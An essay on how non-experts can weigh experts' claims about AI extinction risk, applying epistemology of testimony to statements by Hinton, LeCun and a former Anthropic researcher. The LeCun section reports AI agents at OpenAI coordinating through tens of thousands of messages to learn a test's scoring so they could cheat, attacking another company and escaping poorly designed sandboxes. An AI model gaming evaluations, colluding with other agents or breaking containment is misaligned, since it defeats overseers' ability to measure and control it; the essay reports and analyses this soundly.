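More recently, in November 2025, Kokotajlo and fellow *AI 2027* authors published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own research. They still disagreed about how soon AI would become powerful enough for the scenario to matter. Writing jointly makes it hard to misrepresent an opponent, because the opponent has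 to approve every sentence.

### When changing one's mind is a good sign

In spring 2023, Hinton and Bengio both began to express much more worry about AI in public. Hinton said he had changed his views about how well AI systems could reason. Bengio, who had warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data, now said that the latest language models could pass the Turing test, meaning that people might not be able to tell them from a human in conversation. He also called for a pause in developing stronger models.

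Hinton and Bengio both pointed to something new as the reason they changed their minds, which is more useful to a novice than a change of mood. It also helps to ask which part of the question the evidence bears on. A chatbot that reasons unexpectedly well is a good reason to expect AI to become more capable than people sooner, but it is much weaker evidence about whether such a system would have harmful goals. Hinton's point about manipulation concerns whether people could stop it. In May 2023 Bengio told reporters that his main concern was people misusing AI for cyberattacks and disinformation, so at that stage he had not simply adopted Hinton's view.

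Bengio has since said that he came across the arguments about AI risk years earlier but was slow to take them seriously, partly because researchers want to feel good about their work. His explanation is more believable because it is unflattering. It also suggests that the arguments alone had not been enough to convince him, and that other researchers may be ignoring them for the same reason.

Outsiders can use a simple check to see whether a researcher is updating sensibly. Her present estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she puts the risk at 10% and thinks the next model has an even chance of being impressive. If an impressive model would raise her estimate to 16%, an unimpressive one should lower it to 4%. A researcher who becomes more worried when models improve, but no less worried when they disappoint,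 is not really treating their performance as evidence. Neither is a researcher who dismisses each success as a trick and takes each failure as confirmation of his doubts.

Hinton has twice brought forward his estimate of when AI will become smarter than people. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, two would go in the same direction half the time, so this pattern alone is not suspicious. If he brought the estimate forward five more times, an observer could fairly say that he should have expected those revisions.

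Incentives also affect how much weight a researcher's change of mind deserves. Hinton left Google before he spoke out, and the pause Bengio called for could have hurt Montreal's AI industry, so neither change was obviously convenient. In January 2026 Bengio told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic because of the approach to safe AI he was developing at LawZero. He may be right, but this change also helps the case for his own organisation, so a novice should give it less weight until other researchers have tested the approach.

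Reporters also notice some changes of mind more than others. They interview an AI pioneer who becomes alarmed, but probably not a safety researcher who gradually stops worrying and takes another job, so the number of public converts is a poor guide to which way opinion is moving. A researcher who keeps the same view for ten years, as LeCun has on extinction, may be stubborn or may not have seen any evidence against it. Outsiders can look for the answer in how he responded to particular objections, as in the exchange about the coffee robot.

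### Good conduct can be faked

The philosopher K. R. Harris thinks novices who look for intellectual virtue will often trust the wrong people. According to Time, social media is full of charlatans who present themselves as independent, courageous and open-minded. Legitimate experts may refuse to engage with creationists or promoters of alternative medicine, which makes them look closed-minded.

Harris is even sceptical about dialectical superiority, and suggests that skill at refuting arguments can be a reason to distrust someone. His example is a debate between a scientist and a flat-Earther. The scientist has a limited number of sound arguments, all of them well known, so the flat-Earther can prepare a plausible reply to each. The scientist can't do the same, because an opponent could invent any number of bad arguments. Chatbots have made the flat-Earther's preparation even easier, since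 anyone can now ask one for a list of rebuttals.

This objection is strongest against signs that are easy to fake. Suppose 80% of reliable researchers and 70% of unreliable ones say that they welcome disagreement. A listener who starts out 50% confident that a speaker is reliable should be only about 53% confident after hearing the speaker say this. Charlatans can also make bets with deadlines, publish lists of their own wrong predictions, or summarize an opponent's view in a way the opponent accepts, but these are much harder to fake and carry a risk of exposure.

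Refusing to debate is also weak evidence that a researcher has no answer. The researcher may have answered the same objection in print many times, or may think that the format rewards showmanship. The vote in Toronto does little to disprove that view. Gebru might reasonably decline to debate extinction because she thinks the subject already gets too much attention. A novice can look for a written answer from her or from someone who shares her view. If nobody on that side has answered a well-known objection anywhere, the silence does count against them.

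The comparison with a flat Earth has limits, however. Nearly every scientist rejects that theory, so refusing to discuss it saves time and risks almost nothing. Researchers of equal standing disagree about AI risk, and no consensus entitles either side to treat the other as cranks. LeCun's phrase "science fiction" and Yudkowsky's certainty can each make an opponent seem not worth answering, but a listener has good reason to expect an answer anyway.

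## Applying the criteria to three public statements

A charlatan can fake some of the signs that novices look for in a trustworthy expert. Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) raises a broader problem that would remain even if every speaker were honest. He thinks Goldman's criteria are the right ones, but that using them well already takes expertise, so they don't help people who have no idea whom to believe.

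### Why using the criteria may take an expert

Neil Levy, a philosopher, argues roughly as follows:

1. When experts settle a question outside their own field by assessing the evidence themselves, their conclusions are unreliable, and anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt them.
2. In a dispute that persists, a novice can't use Goldman's criteria to choose a side without settling questions that themselves require expertise, such as whether members of a field defer to each other too much.
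3. Novices are no better equipped to settle those questions than experts from other fields, and usually worse.
4. So a novice's choice between the experts is at least as unreliable as an epistemic trespasser's.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Levy defends one criterion at a time. A well-prepared industry spokesman can outperform a scientist in a debate. Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they are independent enough, but scientists constantly rely on one another, and only someone with inside knowledge can tell healthy reliance from groupthink. In lasting disputes, both sides have people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of being influenced by money.

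Track records are no easier to use. If new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Similarly, the success of neural networks shows that Hinton knew how to make them learn, but it doesn't show that he can tell whether they will become dangerous to people. Levy adds that if a simple check could settle a dispute, people would usually have used it already.

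Levy thinks novices use the criteria to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to its professors. Two people can check credentials equally carefully and reach opposite conclusions because they trust different institutions. Levy doesn't conclude that novices can't learn from experts. He advises them to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful. This advice is especially unhelpful on AI risk, where a listener who trusts the Turing Award judges still has to choose between Hinton and LeCun.

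The second premise is convincing for some questions but too strong for others. An outsider can't easily judge how independent 1,580 researchers' opinions are. But someone who knows nothing about machine learning can notice that Hinton added a caveat, or that Coxon worked at OpenAI for much longer than at Anthropic. Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one.

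### Ways of getting help

The science journalist Kai Kupferschmidt consults specialist after specialist until he hears nothing new. By then he has picked up some of what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise. His practice is consistent with Levy's point that judging experts takes expertise, but it also suggests that an outsider can acquire enough to be useful. Much depends on whom he calls, because a reporter who asked each alignment researcher to recommend the next might soon stop hearing anything new without speaking to anyone outside the alignment community.

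Collins and Evans offer a quicker method, using one expert to test another's claim. This works best when the claim is narrow and the second expert has no stake in the larger dispute. A security engineer can say, without taking a side on human extinction, whether better design would have contained OpenAI's agents. The novice still has to trust the engineer, as Levy could point out, but that trust is easier to justify about sandboxes, which hold or fail every day, than about an event that has never happened.

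In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, the philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that listeners should treat experts as advisers, not authorities. They should weigh an expert's word as evidence against everything else they know, instead of letting it replace their own reasons. Defenders of authority argue that listeners who mix in their own judgement make more mistakes. They cite experiments on guessing whether a green or red light will flash next, in which green flashes 75% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

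Lackey answers that people could do as well as the rats by giving an expert's word enough weight, without ignoring their other reasons. They could do even better by following the expert unless the advice was highly doubtful. People also can't use the authority model to choose between two authorities who contradict each other. Nobody can obey both Hinton and LeCun, but a jury can weigh testimony from experts on both sides.

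An adviser has to be able to explain the advice. Lackey imagines an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on the word of a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but she can't answer his questions, and Lackey thinks she shouldn't state it as an expert. A researcher who repeats a colleague's estimate of extinction risk without knowing how the colleague reached it is in the same position.

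Some novices know too little to weigh advice at all, and Lackey's own example is a person hearing a forensic scientist discuss gunshot residue. She replies that such a person may still have evidence that the scientist is reliable, but Levy thinks novices can't assess that evidence, so her reply won't satisfy him. She also accepts that a listener may learn who explains a subject best without learning who is right. Still, her approach lets a novice learn something from both sides before choosing between them. LeCun's remark that the sandboxes were leaky gives a listener something to ask an engineer about, though Hinton's 10% came with no calculation to examine.

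### Hinton's 10% within a decade

NDTV Profit reported that Derbyshire had put the 10% figure to Hinton in her question, so he was accepting someone else's number as plausible when he called it "not an unreasonable estimate". According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he told the *Guardian* in October that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. The figure in that interview was 10% to 20% over the coming decades.

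The two figures are hard to reconcile. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the total risk would reach 27% after three (1 − 0.9³), which is more than he told the *Guardian*. He might expect the danger to fall sharply after 2036. More likely, he is using a number to mean "take this seriously" and isn't doing this kind of calculation.

The claim combines every component question into one probability. NDTV reported that when Hinton was asked how AI could kill everyone, he mentioned viruses, cyberattacks and "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". He said people had to work out how to design it so that it wouldn't want to. His knowledge of neural networks is relevant to what a future system might want, but much less relevant to whether a virus would reach everyone or whether governments would react in time.

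Hinton left Google in 2023, so he presumably relies mostly on evidence that other outside researchers can see. His interests give little reason to discount the warning, since he has no AI product to sell and still held shares in an AI company when he began giving such warnings. He had great success with neural networks, but several of his predictions were off by years, and he has no set of scored forecasts on comparable questions.

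Hinton's claim is stronger than the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, although that was also 10% among the 1,489 researchers who answered the general question, according to SMARTmania. The question had no ten-year limit and included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so a researcher who answered 10% would normally give a lower figure for extinction by 2036. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more in one of Palisade's interviews, and called that an absurdly high number. His agreement gives Hinton's claim some support, but Palisade didn't choose its interviewees to represent the field.

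A novice therefore has good reason to believe that Hinton, a scientist who understands neural networks, sincerely regards extinction as a serious possibility, but little reason to prefer his 10% to 3% or 25%. The novice would have more reason to trust the figure if Hinton set out the steps behind it and forecasters who disagree with him accepted most of the inputs. His warning would be much less persuasive if researchers outside the AI companies confirmed that some method reliably controlled the aims of much more capable systems.

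### LeCun's "zero concerns"

LeCun used the phrase "zero concerns" about this year's incidents with AI agents, and said separately that he was not worried "at all" about extinction. The first remark is mainly about containment, and the second is about the whole chain of questions. Neither includes a probability, so we couldn't use future events to measure exactly how accurate he was.

LeCun supports the first remark with reasons that other people can check. He says that the agents did as they were told and that the sandboxes were badly designed, and he told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He doesn't work at OpenAI, so he has no obvious access to unpublished evidence about the attack. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged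 more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined in. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

These findings partly support LeCun. The agents were trying to score well on a test that people had set them, which doesn't require a hidden wish to dominate. But the agents themselves chose to attack another company to do it. A person who tells an assistant to get a contract signed hasn't asked for a forged signature, and alignment researchers worry about this gap between the task and the way a system carries it out.

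An OpenAI safety researcher agrees with LeCun that the laboratories understand security poorly but, as Forlini notes, gives this as one of the main reasons AI might do "great harm to the world". If the laboratories are as careless as LeCun believes, they may not prevent even preventable accidents, so his lack of concern has to rest on something else. Presumably it rests on the reasons 박 reported from Seoul, that present systems aren't clever enough and that progress is gradual. Coxon and Hubinger accept that present systems aren't clever enough, so their disagreement with LeCun is about later ones.

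In the same interview LeCun called Dario Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". A novice learns nothing about sandboxes or superhuman AI from those remarks. LeCun's commercial interest matters more. De Agostini reports that his company works on world models (systems meant to represent the physical world), which he expects to displace language models. That is a reason to look for support from someone without a competing product, and Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at a French public research institute, provides some. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term, and he approaches AI as an economic phenomenon. His objection doesn't seem to depend on LeCun's case against language models, but it is aimed at the whole framing of the risk and barely addresses any particular step.

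LeCun's claim about containment is plausible and fairly close to what the investigators found, although security specialists are better qualified to judge it than he is. It would be wrong if capable agents broke out of a sandbox that independent specialists had examined and approved. His reassurance about extinction is much weaker because it depends on a forecast about future systems. If outside teams repeatedly tried and failed to make far more capable agents escape, his reassurance would depend less on that forecast and be easier to accept.

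### Coxon's report about his colleagues

Coxon wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Taken literally, this is a claim about what developers believe. Reporting what colleagues say doesn't require understanding alignment, and Coxon had the access to do it. He is in the position of Goldman's eyewitness, so a listener can ask what he was in a position to hear and who else heard it.

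He spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI and only about four months at Anthropic. According to International Business Times Australia, he also wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. He therefore had the least time to observe the staff who best fit his description. His remark about OpenAI also shows that he was not claiming that everyone building AI shares the belief.

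Coxon's main corroboration comes from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Stanciuc reports that Hubinger's estimate was for the next decade, which means until 2036, so he confirmed the belief without clearly confirming the date. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Coxon also told WIRED that he had heard the phrase "crunch time" from colleagues at Anthropic, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

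Some evidence didn't come from public statements. *New York Times* reporters saw messages in an Anthropic company chat after Coxon resigned, including one in which an employee had written, "It's what we've all been saying." The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* carries their report, which also draws on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies. Six of the sources said some workers were urging executives to pause development. People writing to colleagues have less reason to perform for the public, so the messages are better evidence than another post on X would be.

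According to the Albanian site Mesazhi, the BBC interviewed several people who disagreed with the warnings and had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind. Some laughed at the warnings. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there thought his new fear was exaggerated because he offered few details and little evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that led to people's deaths. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs an AI safety company, said people in the industry had discussed the idea for years and had not suddenly come to believe that AI would kill everyone.

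These interviews refute the claim that everyone building AI believes it could kill us all, but not the claim that many do. Mesazhi names nobody from Anthropic among the doubters. Jain's remark supports part of Coxon's account, since it implies that the subject was familiar inside the companies long before September. So does Jordan's attempt to dismiss the alarm. He told Cerf that researchers don't share it, but that such discussions are common among the young people who work at these companies.

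Newspaper quotes and BBC interviews cannot show how common the belief is. In a company of 2,000 people, reporters could choose from 200 believers if only one in ten held it, and from 200 doubters if nine in ten did. An anonymous survey asking every employee for a probability by 2030 and by 2036 would settle most of the question. Coxon's claim would fail even in its narrower form if few people at Anthropic gave more than a token probability. If most technical staff at all the leading companies gave a substantial one, even the broad version would be largely right.

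Coxon's interests matter less when others can confirm his claim. Jordan says that young people who resign like this attract attention and already have their stock options. That fits Coxon's OpenAI shares but not his Anthropic ones, which by his own account hadn't vested. Coxon's separate accusation that neither company acts responsibly has weaker support. According to Mint, he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors but feared what would happen as the pressure grew.

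So it is reasonable to believe that many people at Anthropic, including senior safety researchers, think AI could cause human extinction fairly soon. The phrase "by the end of the decade" and the extension to the whole industry have less support. Even if the whole claim were true, it would be only modest evidence that AI is likely to kill everyone, because these employees talk to one another every day and many chose Anthropic because they were already worried. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear the consequences of their work. Their distress is evidence that they are sincere, which makes it harder to believe that the alarm is just marketing, but they could still be wrong.

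### Why the criteria don't add up to a score

Marks for credentials, interests, agreement, record and conduct overlap, so adding them up to decide which speaker to believe would count some evidence more than once. Suppose researchers who are reliable on AI risk are twice as likely as unreliable ones to have won a major prize, twice as likely to have their colleagues' praise, and twice as likely to appear on television. Someone who treated these as three independent signs would multiply the three ratios to get a likelihood ratio of 8, and would go from 50% to 89% confidence in a speaker who had all three.

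The second and third signs have to be judged among people who already have the first. Nearly all famous prizewinners get praise and invitations, whether or not they are reliable on AI risk. A listener who already knows about Hinton's prizes therefore learns almost nothing more about his reliability from his colleagues' admiration or his appearance on *Newsnight*. The combined ratio is close to 2, so the listener's confidence should rise only to about 67%. The same applies to LeCun.

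Sometimes the criteria overlap, and the same fact counts for a speaker on one and against them on another. Coxon and Hubinger could see what their colleagues believed because they worked at Anthropic, but working there also gave them friends, shared assumptions and a financial interest. An outsider without those ties would usually have seen less. Subtracting a score for interests from a score for access would hide the useful fact that other witnesses can check this particular claim.

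The criteria also help with different questions. A prize for work on neural networks is relevant to how a system learns, and a good forecasting record is relevant to a prediction about when something will happen. Neither makes up for a lack of access when the question is what Anthropic's staff believe. Levy could add that weighting the criteria already requires expert judgement. A novice avoids some of this difficulty by starting with the claim, asking what kind of evidence could support it, and using only the criteria relevant to that evidence.

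### What to print beside the quotation

Most people will never do this, and they don't need to if an editor does some of it for them. Levy observes that television viewers and newspaper readers respond to small cues, such as a caption giving the speaker's institution and position. He thinks this is rational because they trust the outlet to have chosen someone who would pass a closer check. Audiences therefore rely heavily on captions, and "AI expert" or "godfather of AI" is too little information to justify that reliance.

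Four facts would help with any quotation about AI risk. For these three statements, they might look like this:

| | Hinton | LeCun | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field of competence | how neural networks learn | how neural networks learn | training language models |
| Interests | no AI product; held shares in an AI company in 2023 | founder of a company developing an alternative to language models | holds OpenAI shares; left Anthropic before receiving any |
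| Hedge or limit | says nobody knows how to estimate this risk | "zero concerns" was about recent incidents; no probability given | "could", with no probability; describes colleagues' beliefs |
| Where other researchers stand | about half of those surveyed said 10% or more, but for a broader outcome with no deadline | Hinton and Bengio are worried; Jordan is not | Hubinger agrees; several people from other companies told the BBC they doubt it |

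The last row needs the most care, because an editor can make a speaker look mainstream or eccentric by choosing whom to compare him with. The editor should tell readers whether the comparison comes from a survey or a few interviews and, if it comes from a survey, name it and give the response rate.

A company that publicises its own scientist's opinion should disclose the same four facts, as well as whether managers approved the text and whether the speaker's contract limits criticism of the company. Speakers can disclose some of this themselves. According to SMARTmania, when Palisade's interviewers brought up marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

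Levy wants larger-scale changes, so that the signals people already respond to match reliability more closely. He compares these changes to the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller personally. He warns that they could give governments or companies too much power. A fuller caption carries less of that danger, since it doesn't stop anyone from speaking.

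Four facts won't always fit on a screen or in a headline. If only one fits, it should usually be the hedge, because a curious reader can look up Hinton's prizes or LeCun's company in a minute but is unlikely to look for a caveat that the editor cut.
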